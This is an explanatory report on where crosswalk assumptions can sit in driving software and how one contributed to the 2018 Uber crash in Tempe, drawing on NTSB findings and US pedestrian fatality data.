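# Crosswalk rules and open-ended perception in driving systems: should software look for pedestrians only where it finds a crosswalk?

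## Where in a driving system can a crosswalk rule sit?

A driving system is software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into steering, acceleration and braking. To keep it from hitting pedestrians, its designers can write conditions by hand, such as a rule that it consider pedestrians only near a crosswalk, or they can try to make it detect people anywhere. The choice comes up in driverless taxis and in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent.

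Suppose a person steps off the kerb of a two-lane street, 100 metres from the nearest painted crossing, and walks across at an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres per second. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide. A car in the far lane is 50 metres away, approaching at 50 km/h. If neither changes speed or direction, the car will hit the person in about three and a half seconds. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 19 metres to stop, so the software has a little over two seconds to detect the person, predict the collision and start braking. Should the distance to the crosswalk matter during those two seconds?

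### From sensor reading to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline, a series of programs that each pass their result to the next. In detection, an early stage, the software finds that something is there, for example from a clump of lidar points above the road surface. Classification labels the object as a pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle, for instance, and some systems keep an "unknown" label for anything else. Tracking matches current sensor readings with those from a moment earlier, so that the software records one person with a speed and a direction instead of a series of unrelated detections.

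Prediction estimates where that person will be over the next several seconds. The software often assumes a goal (a destination or manoeuvre, such as "cross to the other side") and draws a path towards it. Planning then picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and control turns the plan into pressure on the brakes.

Automatic emergency braking uses a shorter version of the same chain. It detects people in the car's path and brakes if the driver can no longer avoid them. According to *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020), it generally looks only one to two seconds ahead and typically extrapolates from motion alone. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 to 28 metres in that time, while the firm stop described above takes 19 metres. Emergency braking can be harder than that, but because it is a last resort, it may only make the impact less severe.

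Crosswalks enter this chain through either a camera or a stored map. A camera can supply them if a network has learned to recognise the stripes. This works on unmapped streets but fails when the paint has worn off or a van is covering it. For a stored map in Autoware, an open-source driving system, a map maker selects "Crosswalk" from a panel and draws the shape over a three-dimensional scan of the street. Autoware's *Crosswalk attribute* lists these steps as preparation that the system's crosswalk program needs to operate. A rule that applies "near a crosswalk" therefore applies only near crosswalks in the software's data. That data may omit a crossing that the city painted last month, as well as the unpainted crossings that US state laws commonly recognise at intersections.

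A programmer can make a driving system depend on crosswalks at several points by writing a rule branch, which is a hand-written "if this, then that". The system can also come to depend on crosswalks without anyone writing such a rule. People who argue about "crosswalk rules" often fail to distinguish these cases, although they affect the person in the street very differently.

### Before detection: do not search

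The bluntest version limits where the software looks.

```
search_area = everything within 20 m of a known crosswalk
people = find_people(sensor_data inside search_area)
```

The person in the scene is 100 metres from the crossing and is never added to the list of detected objects. Without a label, track or predicted path for the person, the planner treats the road as empty and the car holds 50 km/h. The camera may have recorded the person clearly, but no program examines that part of the image. An emergency brake that uses the same list also fails, and only one with its own detection might still react.

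This is a hard condition. When its test fails, it blocks a later step entirely, even if there is other evidence, such as the person waving, running or standing still in the middle of the lane.

Published driving software does contain map conditions this early, though the ones documented here follow the road, not the crosswalk. Apollo, the open-source platform of the Chinese company Baidu, removes lidar points outside the mapped road surface and junctions, which gets rid of most buildings and trees. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the neural network that follows this filter still computes its features from all the points by default, but it passes on only obstacles inside the mapped area. The person in the scene enters that area with the first step off the kerb. A second earlier they were on the pavement, outside the area, and the default margin around it is zero, so this part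 of the software may have no record of them walking up to the kerb.

A filter just after detection can have much the same effect, because later steps never receive what it discards. The one in Autoware's *detected_object_validation* drops objects outside the mapped lanes and can be switched on or off for each class. The listed defaults turn it on for "unknown" objects and off for pedestrians. Somebody waiting on the verge therefore stays in the data if the classifier returns "pedestrian", but is dropped if an umbrella or a pushed bicycle makes it return "unknown". Autoware justifies filtering by map on the grounds that vehicles mostly keep to the drivable area, but this is much less true of people. Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes* calls an earlier filter a "temporary workaround", which engineers added because obstacles off the map, many of them spurious, kept interrupting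 a parking manoeuvre.

### In prediction: do not expect a crossing

Here the software finds the person and tracks them. What changes is the list of things they might do next.

```
if near_crosswalk(person): paths = [carry on, cross the road]
else:                      paths = [carry on along the road]
```

In the scene, the planner now receives a forecast that the person's path will never meet the car's. Each new sensor reading contradicts the forecast a little more, but as long as the second line applies, the software keeps producing the same kind of forecast. The planner has no basis for braking until the person is in the car's lane, two and a half seconds after the first step. By then the car is 15 metres away, 19 metres too close for a firm stop. Hard braking might or might not save the person. An assumption about where pedestrians cross, made at this same step, played a part in the 2018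 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman crossing mid-block.

The `else` line matters a great deal. The older build of Autoware's predictor described in *map_based_prediction* also has a special case for crosswalks. It gives a person who moves towards a crosswalk or stops near it an additional predicted path to the other side. Everywhere else, it extends the person's current motion in a straight line. That is good enough for the person in the scene, who is already walking across, because the straight line runs right in front of the car. It doesn't help a person standing at the same kerb who is about to step off. At a crosswalk, the software would allow for them to cross, but here it extends a speed of zero, so the warning comes only when they take their first step.

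The prediction stage can also use the crosswalk to set a soft prior, a starting probability taken from context that strong evidence can overcome. Suppose that 2 in 100 people standing at a kerb with no crosswalk are about to cross, and that a step into the road is 200 times as likely from someone who is about to cross as from someone who is not. After the step, the odds of a crossing go from 2:98 to roughly 4:1, a probability of 80%. At a crosswalk the starting probability would be higher, so the software would predict a crossing sooner, but it can predict one in either place. Requiring a crosswalk amounts to setting the starting probability to zero everywhere else, and no evidence can raise it from there.

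*Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Wu, Ruenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines cues from the surroundings into a probability distribution over where a pedestrian will go, without needing a list of possible goals beforehand. With such a distribution, a planner can ease off for a 20% chance of a crossing and brake for an 80% chance.

### In planning: do not yield, or do

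By this point the software has detected the person and predicted the crossing correctly. What remains is whether the car gives way.

```
if predicted_path enters crosswalk_zone and arrival times are close: yield
else: keep driving
```

In outline, the program described in Autoware's *Crosswalk* draws an attention area that extends a set number of metres on either side of the mapped crossing and picks out people whose predicted paths enter it. For each person, it compares how long the car and the person will take to reach the point where their paths meet. The car drives on if one will be well clear before the other arrives, and the program plans a stop if the times are close.

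This program does nothing for the person 100 metres away. If no other part of the planner responded to pedestrians, the car would hit someone whom every earlier step had handled correctly.

The part of the system that applies the crosswalk rule need not be the only part that responds to pedestrians. Autoware's *Run Out* describes a companion program that applies no crosswalk test. It computes when the car's outline and a moving person's outline will overlap. On the default settings, it plans a slowdown after a tenth of a second of continuous predicted collision and a stop after half a second. In the scene, the car travels 7 of the 50 metres in that half-second, which leaves ample room to stop if detection and prediction have worked. However, whoever configures the system has to switch the program on, and can also mark areas of the map where it ignores people. By default, no areas are marked.

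So the same two lines of code can be harmless or deadly depending on what runs beside them. A cautionary rule can only add attention, slowing or stopping, while an exempting rule lets the system ignore something it would otherwise consider. The crosswalk rule is cautionary when it runs next to a program that watches the whole street, because it adds a reason to stop at crosswalks. When it runs alone, its `else` line exempts the car from yielding everywhere else.

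The same software can contain both kinds of rule. Autoware has an optional cautionary setting that slows the car for a crosswalk when something blocks the view of it, even with nobody in sight. *Others*, a set of instructions for Autoware map makers, describes an exempting rule. When they draw a line as a fence or guard rail, the software cuts off the predicted path of anyone behind it, on the assumption that people there cannot jump out into the road. This is sensible while the fence stands, but if somebody takes it down and nobody corrects the map, the software still cuts off the predicted paths of people who can now walk into the road. A mistaken cautionary rule slows the car needlessly, which does some harm but usually less than a mistaken exemption.

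### In training: nobody writes the rule

The remaining place has no `if` in it. Many driving systems now learn part of their behaviour, either by imitating recorded human driving or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and collects a numerical reward for good ones. Suppose that its designers define the reward like this:

```
reward = progress_to_destination
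         - penalty_for_speeding_near_an_occupied_crosswalk
```

The formula gives the model an extra incentive to slow for people at crosswalks but not for people elsewhere, though it does not exempt the rest of the street. A collection of recordings in which nearly everyone crosses at a crosswalk can have a similar effect.

It is hard to predict how such a model will respond to the person in the scene, and nobody can find out by reading the code. It may brake normally, brake late, or behave differently by day and at night. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car with a reward that penalised speeding near both crosswalk users and jaywalkers (people who cross where the law forbids it). The car still drove 2.65 metres per second faster close to jaywalkers than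 close to crosswalk users.

The question matters most for end-to-end models, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat Tesla's 2024 release of version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software as the turning point, because one neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The end-to-end label covers a wide range of designs. Some of these models skip the detection and prediction steps and others learn them as side tasks, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end when its training aims at the final driving action or path, and they point out that many influential systems of this kind keep structured intermediate stages and safety filters. A hand-written crosswalk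 rule can sit in such a filter after the network, even if the network itself contains no such rule.

End-to-end learning also differs from open-ended perception, which should register anything relevant without a fixed list of objects, places or situations. A model trained end to end may still respond weakly to people away from crosswalks. Open-ended search is also possible in a traditional pipeline, which can check the whole scene for anything solid without using a crosswalk rule.

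Most systems combine hand-written rules and learned components. Apollo's lidar pipeline begins with the hand-written map filter, then uses a neural network to score every cell of a grid laid over the scene. A hand-set threshold of 0.5 determines which cells count as part of an object, and a tracker with a hand-specified motion model follows those objects over time. Designers choose between rules and learning separately for each step, and they can decide how to use the crosswalk in the same way. For instance, the system could search for people everywhere, use the crosswalk as a soft prior in prediction, and let it affect planning only by adding caution.

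## What part did the crosswalk assumption play in the 2018 Tempe crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the self-driving division of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber had fitted it with an experimental driving system and put an employee, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing between intersections, about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. She came from a median strip that had a brick pattern resembling a footpath, but also signs telling people to use the crosswalk.

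The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its investigation twenty months after the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its conclusions, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* focuses on the software. Together they give enough detail to trace how a crosswalk assumption affected a real system, from the first radar reading to the impact.

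### From detection to impact

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres into the road. The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (71 km/h), and she still had to cross the left-hand lane to reach its path. The table condenses the log the NTSB compiled from the car's data. The first label came from radar and the others from lidar.

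| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
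| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but until the final 0.2 seconds this was only because the software had planned a right turn at the next intersection. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

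The label "pedestrian" never appears in the log. In Uber's system, an object's label determined what the software expected it to do. A wrong label need not otherwise lead to a collision, since a car should avoid hitting a cyclist or an unknown object too.

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history (the positions already recorded for it). It generally gave an object in a traffic lane with the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, assumed that the object would stay where it was, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. The crosswalk assumption was part of how the software assigned goals, since pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either.

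Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. It then treated the object as new and had only one position for it, which isn't enough to calculate speed or direction. In the log, the object received a new label and a stationary forecast at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds. The same thing happened several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown her movement.

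The software forecast the wrong path even when its label was stable. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact it kept the label "bicycle", which gave it a full second of history, but it kept forecasting a cyclist riding along the left lane while the person walked across it. The NTSB warns that path prediction involved more factors than its table lists, but the lane-following goal seems to have outweighed the observed motion. The forecasts in the log therefore came from an assumption about lanes. This resembles the crosswalk assumption, because in both cases the software infers where something is going from where it is.

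The last design choice concerned emergency braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise set off extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

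### Was the car looking for people only at crosswalks?

The car's radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, far from any crosswalk, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. Many people wrongly believe that nobody had told the car to look for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the bluntest version of this mistake is the headline of Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*. Nothing in the NTSB's description matches the crosswalk-only search sketched earlier.

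A more careful version concerns classification. According to an NTSB document that McCausland (2019) quotes but does not name in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, the car could not "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* makes the same claim, and *Blind Spot*, an item in an AI newsletter, describes the crosswalk as a feature that the model used to classify pedestrians. If these accounts are right, the crosswalk assumption applied one step before the goal rule and did much more harm, because it would have kept the system from ever labeling Herzberg correctly.

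In one sentence of its final report, the NTSB attributes both the missing pedestrian label and the wrong predicted path to the pedestrian crossing where there was no crosswalk, and adds that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Taken alone, that sentence seems to describe a classifier that recognizes pedestrians only at crosswalks.

Two other passages in the same report suggest that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, the NTSB writes that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. In its account of path prediction, the NTSB writes that the software might still use the observed velocity of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to predict a mid-block crossing, provided that it continually detected and classified the person as a pedestrian. That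 condition would have been pointless if the software could classify people as pedestrians only near crosswalks.

So the sentence about jaywalking is probably a loose summary of the rule about goals. Some doubt remains because, according to McCausland, Uber told the NTSB that it had since added jaywalkers to the system's "recognized objects", which could refer to classification. But "recognize" is vague, and the detailed description of the software deserves more weight. The wording in Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019), that the vehicle "couldn't anticipate the actions of jaywalkers", fits that description best.

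The NTSB gives no specific technical reason why the software failed to label her correctly, and notes only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. A person pushing a bicycle has an unusual outline, and the system's forward camera recording shows her only from about two seconds before impact. Both may have contributed, though the NTSB does not attribute the mislabeling to either.

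### Would removing the crosswalk rule have saved her?

If Uber had changed this one rule before the crash, so that the software could give any pedestrian the goal of crossing the road, wherever they were, the log would have been the same and the car would still have hit Herzberg, on the more likely reading of the report. The new goal would have applied only to objects labelled "pedestrian", and the software never gave Herzberg that label. It would still have treated her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

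If Uber had instead kept the rule, but the software had labelled her a pedestrian from the first lidar detection onward, it could have measured her walking speed and extended her path across the road into the car's lane. The older Autoware predictor does much the same for people away from crosswalks. With more than four seconds left, such a forecast could have come in time. The NTSB writes only that the software "might" have predicted a crossing in these conditions.

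The crosswalk rule was still dangerous. With a goal, the software could predict the movement of an object it had just relabelled and had no history for. Without a goal, its prediction for a pedestrian depended entirely on the object's history, and therefore on the label staying the same from one reading to the next. For anyone crossing mid-block, including someone with a bicycle at night, the rule removed the one kind of forecast that could have worked despite an unstable label. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but if it had, even briefly, a crossing goal might have produced a warning.

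Keeping the object's history when its label changed might have helped more. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the software would have had three seconds of positions, all moving the same way across the road. But it spent a second forecasting a cyclist in the left lane, which suggests that history alone might not have been enough while the software still assigned a lane-following goal. Allowing for movement by objects labelled "other" would have corrected another fault. The NTSB does not rank these faults. It attributes the wrong prediction to three things together: the system did not identify her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history with each new label, and it could not assign a goal of jaywalking.

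### How early did the car need to brake?

The system's braking limits determine how late a correct forecast could have come and still allowed a full stop. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second). The jerk limit made its braking build up gradually, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force.

```
time to reach full braking    7 / 5                       = 1.4 s
distance covered meanwhile    19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6   ≈ 25 m
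speed at that point           19.7 − 5 × 1.4² / 2         ≈ 14.8 m/s
further distance to stop      14.8² / (2 × 7)             ≈ 16 m
total                         25 + 16                     ≈ 41 m
```

At 44 mph a car covers 41 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least that long before impact. At that moment the software was predicting a bicycle travelling along the neighbouring lane. It recognised the emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when, going by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres away and needed roughly 40 to stop. (The NTSB's preliminary figure, which Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises, was 1.3 seconds.)

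The software's braking limits had already ruled out a stop when action suppression, its much-criticized one-second delay, began. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The design would not have allowed even that, since it reserved hard braking for collisions it could still prevent. Without the delay, the software would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. The alert might have been more useful than the slowdown, because the operator would have heard it before she looked up.

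The brakes could slow the car much faster. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared) on that road. If it had braked at that rate from the first instant, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, almost exactly the distance that remained. Brakes take a moment to build pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

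The car also did not have to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. She was moving, so a car that arrived slightly later could have passed behind her. This matters for the simulation Volvo ran after the crash.

The XC90 came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation deactivated it whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the system detected that she was on a collision course from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations,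 because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. At 44 mph, the car would be 50 metres away about two and a half seconds before impact, half a second before Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from Uber's forward camera. Volvo's camera was different and may have seen better, but assuming ideal sensors in the dark is generous. A physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This simpler system, a separate safety channel in ordinary XC90s, might have saved Herzberg without any change to Uber's crosswalk rule.

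### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with new software, which could assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing mid-block. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the possible goals to predict its path. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

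The new jerk limit lets the car reach full permitted braking in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the car had begun braking under this limit 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 24 mph.

To see how the changes might have affected the outcome, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It then began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, nearly twice the 2.1 seconds that the old limits required. According to the final report, this would have prevented the crash.

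We can't tell from the replay how much of this was due to the new crossing goal. The September version included all the changes to prediction and emergency handling, plus others that the NTSB does not list. It also labelled Herzberg correctly, which the old software never did. Uber ran the test itself, on a single crash that its engineers had good reason to study closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other people on other streets.

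Uber said that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for hazards that were not there. But at the time it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with a maximum of 45 mph in Tempe. At low speed a car has more time to recheck a doubtful reading before it must brake hard, so the result may not carry over to faster roads.

### The operator and the probable cause

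The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted around 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

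That estimate may be too harsh on the operator. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, calls both the police and the NTSB reports "severely flawed" and objects in particular that the police ignored documented evidence that people perform worse when they supervise self-driving vehicles. The NTSB does describe "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails, and writes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But its estimate is for an attentive driver, and it is unclear how many people would have stayed attentive on a route that this operator had completed 73 times with the system driving.

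The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. The crosswalk assumption comes up in a separate finding rather than in the statement of probable cause. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its system, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path as she crossed mid-block.

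Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely encountered them while the system was driving, although the report's analysis later changes "routinely" to "occasionally". Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operator training also covered jaywalkers, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, and trainees practised on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber thus relied on its operators to anticipate jaywalking, for which its software had no goal. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

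## Are real crossings too messy for built-in assumptions?

Uber's operators encountered jaywalkers on a single route in Tempe, and national crash records suggest the city is not unusual. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in the United States. Of these, 5,279 (74.6%) died away from intersections, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's annual report, *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). From 2015 to 2024, the share stayed between 72.9% and 76.6%.

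NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator, covers the same deaths but sorts them by where the person was when hit. It found that 73% were away from intersections, 18% were at intersections and 9% were in other places, such as road shoulders, medians and bicycle lanes. Some of those other places may have been right next to an intersection.

Neither figure is the share of people who died outside crosswalks, because some crosswalks are mid-block, away from any intersection, and someone who cuts diagonally across an intersection may be outside all of its crosswalks. An older U.S. Department of Transportation estimate comes closer, putting more than half of pedestrian deaths at unmarked places away from intersections. If that still holds, software that searched only at crosswalks would miss more than half of the pedestrians who die, or somewhat fewer if it also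 searched a few metres to either side.

### Where people die and where they cross

Not all of these people were crossing the road. About one in six pedestrian deaths (16.6%) happened on interstates and freeways, where victims include stranded motorists, construction workers, first responders and tow truck drivers, according to GHSA. Even if all of those deaths were away from intersections, excluding them would lower the national share only from 75% to about 70%. Some of the other victims were probably walking along a road, since 62% of all pedestrian deaths happened where there was no sidewalk. The distinction matters little for driving software, because people who are changing a tyre, like jaywalkers, are away from crosswalks.

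From 2018 to 2022, most pedestrian deaths in both urban and rural areas happened away from intersections. Going by the counts in the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Safety*, the share was 72% in urban areas and 92% in rural ones.

The Federal Highway Administration (2013) observed where people crossed on 20 blocks in the Washington, DC, area, counting more than 70,000 daytime crossings. The blocks averaged 390 feet (119 metres) in length, and each had a marked crosswalk at both ends. On the average block, 13.89% of crossings took place away from the crosswalks. When the agency pooled all the crossings, it reported 89% in the marked crosswalks, which leaves 11% elsewhere.

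The deaths that best match these counts are those on urban streets in daylight. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Assessment of Pedestrian Roadway Crossing Behavior* (2014), about 64% of them happened on the road away from intersections.

| What the figures count | Away from intersections | At intersections |
|---|---|---|
| All US pedestrian deaths, 2024, by crash location (GHSA) | 75% | 25% |
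| All US pedestrian deaths, 2024, by the person's position (NHTSA) | 73% | 18% |
| Urban daytime deaths, 1994–2009 (Federal Highway Administration) | 64% | 30% |
| Daytime crossings on 20 blocks, average per block (Federal Highway Administration) | 14% | 86% |

The table can't give a reliable estimate of how much deadlier it is to cross away from an intersection than at one. Dividing the third row by the fourth gives a ratio of about 13, but the deaths come from the whole country, including wide, fast roads far from any crosswalk, while the crossings come from 20 blocks where people had a marked crosswalk nearby. The observers also counted only one of the two crosswalks on each block. If the other was just as busy, the mid-block share drops to about 7%. A better national ratio would need a consistent national measure of how much people walk, and NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* notes that none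 exists.

Still, a programmer who assumed that people cross at crosswalks would have been right nearly nine times in ten on those blocks, but the assumption fails for most of the pedestrians who die. A designer who tested it on ordinary daytime crossings could easily conclude that it was safe, and would learn little about night-time, when 76% of pedestrian deaths occur.

The share ranged from 3.02% to 36.55% across blocks. The block with the highest share had a wide, grassy median where people could wait for a gap in traffic, and the shortest route between a subway station and a neighbourhood ran straight across the road. Herzberg also crossed from a median, though nobody knows whether she chose it for that reason.

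The Federal Highway Administration tried to predict each crossing's location from features of the street, including the distance between crosswalks, traffic volume, bus stops, barriers and the width of the road. Its model was right for 90% of crossings on average, while always guessing "crosswalk" would have been right for 86%. The model helped more on the block with the median, where always guessing "crosswalk" would have been right only 63% of the time. The model was at least 80% accurate on every block. Street features therefore help predict where people cross, but a useful prediction needs much more than the presence of a crosswalk, and even with all these features the model was wrong about one crossing in ten.

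Behaviour during the crossing is just as hard to reduce to a rule. In the Washington counts, people crossing away from a crosswalk gave way to cars more often than people in crosswalks did, as one might expect, since they usually lack the right of way. Drivers, however, gave way to both groups equally often. Earlier research cited in the 2014 report found instead that people at crosswalks were more likely to give way. A built-in rule based on either finding would have been wrong on the streets where the other was observed.

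### What counts as a crosswalk?

This report has so far mostly used "crosswalk" to mean stripes on the road, but US state laws commonly recognise unpainted crosswalks too. These follow the line the sidewalks would take if they continued across an intersection. In the middle of a block, a crosswalk exists only if it is marked.

Software that identifies crosswalks by their stripes misses many legal ones. California's driver handbook requires drivers to take care at a crossing "whether or not the crosswalk is marked by painted lines". Someone walking across an unpainted intersection is using a crosswalk, but a stripe detector would place them outside one. A programmer could fix this by treating every intersection as a crosswalk, but the software would then have to determine what counts as an intersection, including whether alleys and car park exits do, and where a sidewalk would run on a street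 without one.

Laws about crossing outside crosswalks also vary. Arizona state law forbids pedestrians to cross outside a marked crosswalk between two adjacent intersections that both have working traffic signals. It allows other mid-block crossings if the pedestrian yields to vehicles. The state also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, even one who is crossing illegally.

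Some places have loosened their rules. Since January 2023, police in California may stop someone for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks in 2025. Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, although it bans pedestrians from motorways. According to an article in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, traces the American offence to intensive lobbying by car manufacturers in the early 1920s, partly to prevent strict speed limits.

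A company whose driving software assumes that pedestrians cross only where the law allows would need a legal map of every city it operates in, and would have to update it whenever a legislature or city council changed the crossing rules. Even a perfect map would show only who has the right of way, not whether somebody is in front of the car.

### How reliably can software find one?

For example, a camera 1.5 metres above the ground might view a person in the road and a crosswalk, both 50 metres away. The person is 1.7 metres tall, and the crosswalk's stripes are 3 metres long in the direction of travel.

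```
vertical angle of the person      1.7 / 50              ≈ 0.034 radians
vertical angle of the crosswalk   1.5 / 50 − 1.5 / 53   ≈ 0.0017 radians
```

In the image, the person is about 20 times as tall as the crosswalk, which shrinks to a thin strip because the camera views it at a shallow angle. The strip is wide, and a network may recognise it from its regular pattern, but a parked car or a slight rise in the road can hide all of it while leaving most of a person visible. Software that looks for people only where it finds a crosswalk may therefore have to find the harder object first.

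*From Pedestrian Detection to Crosswalk Estimation* (Greer and Trivedi, 2022) reviews earlier methods and names cracks and other damage to the paint as a significant problem for cameras. Lidar offers only limited help. According to research the paper cites, crosswalks and other painted markings are the hardest class for software to pick out in three-dimensional laser maps of cities, probably because paint has almost no height and the software has to rely on how strongly the surface reflects the laser. Snow hides the markings from both sensors, but people still cross there.

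A stored map avoids these problems, but it goes out of date. If roadworks close a crosswalk and send people across the street 30 metres further on, the map still shows the old crossing, and workers may reopen the street before anyone updates the map.

If software looks for pedestrians only where it finds a crosswalk, the planner can miss even people who follow the law, because the software may not detect their crosswalk. Take 1,000 crossings with the same split as the average Washington block, 861 inside marked crosswalks and 139 outside them. Suppose the software's recall, the share of real crosswalks it finds, is 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration. It then misses the 139 people outside and about 43 of those inside, or 182 in all. If worn paint or snow cuts recall to 80%, it misses 311.

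Precision matters much less for such a rule. If the software mistakes a patch of shadow for a crosswalk, it searches for people in one more place, which does no harm. If a rule instead slows the car at crosswalks as a precaution, the same mistake slows the car needlessly. When the software misses a crosswalk, the car loses that extra precaution, but the software still searches for people as usual. A single recall or precision figure is therefore of little use for judging safety unless we know which kind of rule depends on it.

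### Working backwards from where people walk

Greer and Trivedi located crosswalks, including unmarked ones, from the positions where sensors had detected people, rather than relying on crosswalks to find or predict pedestrians. Their method needs only those positions, not a map or a view of the paint.

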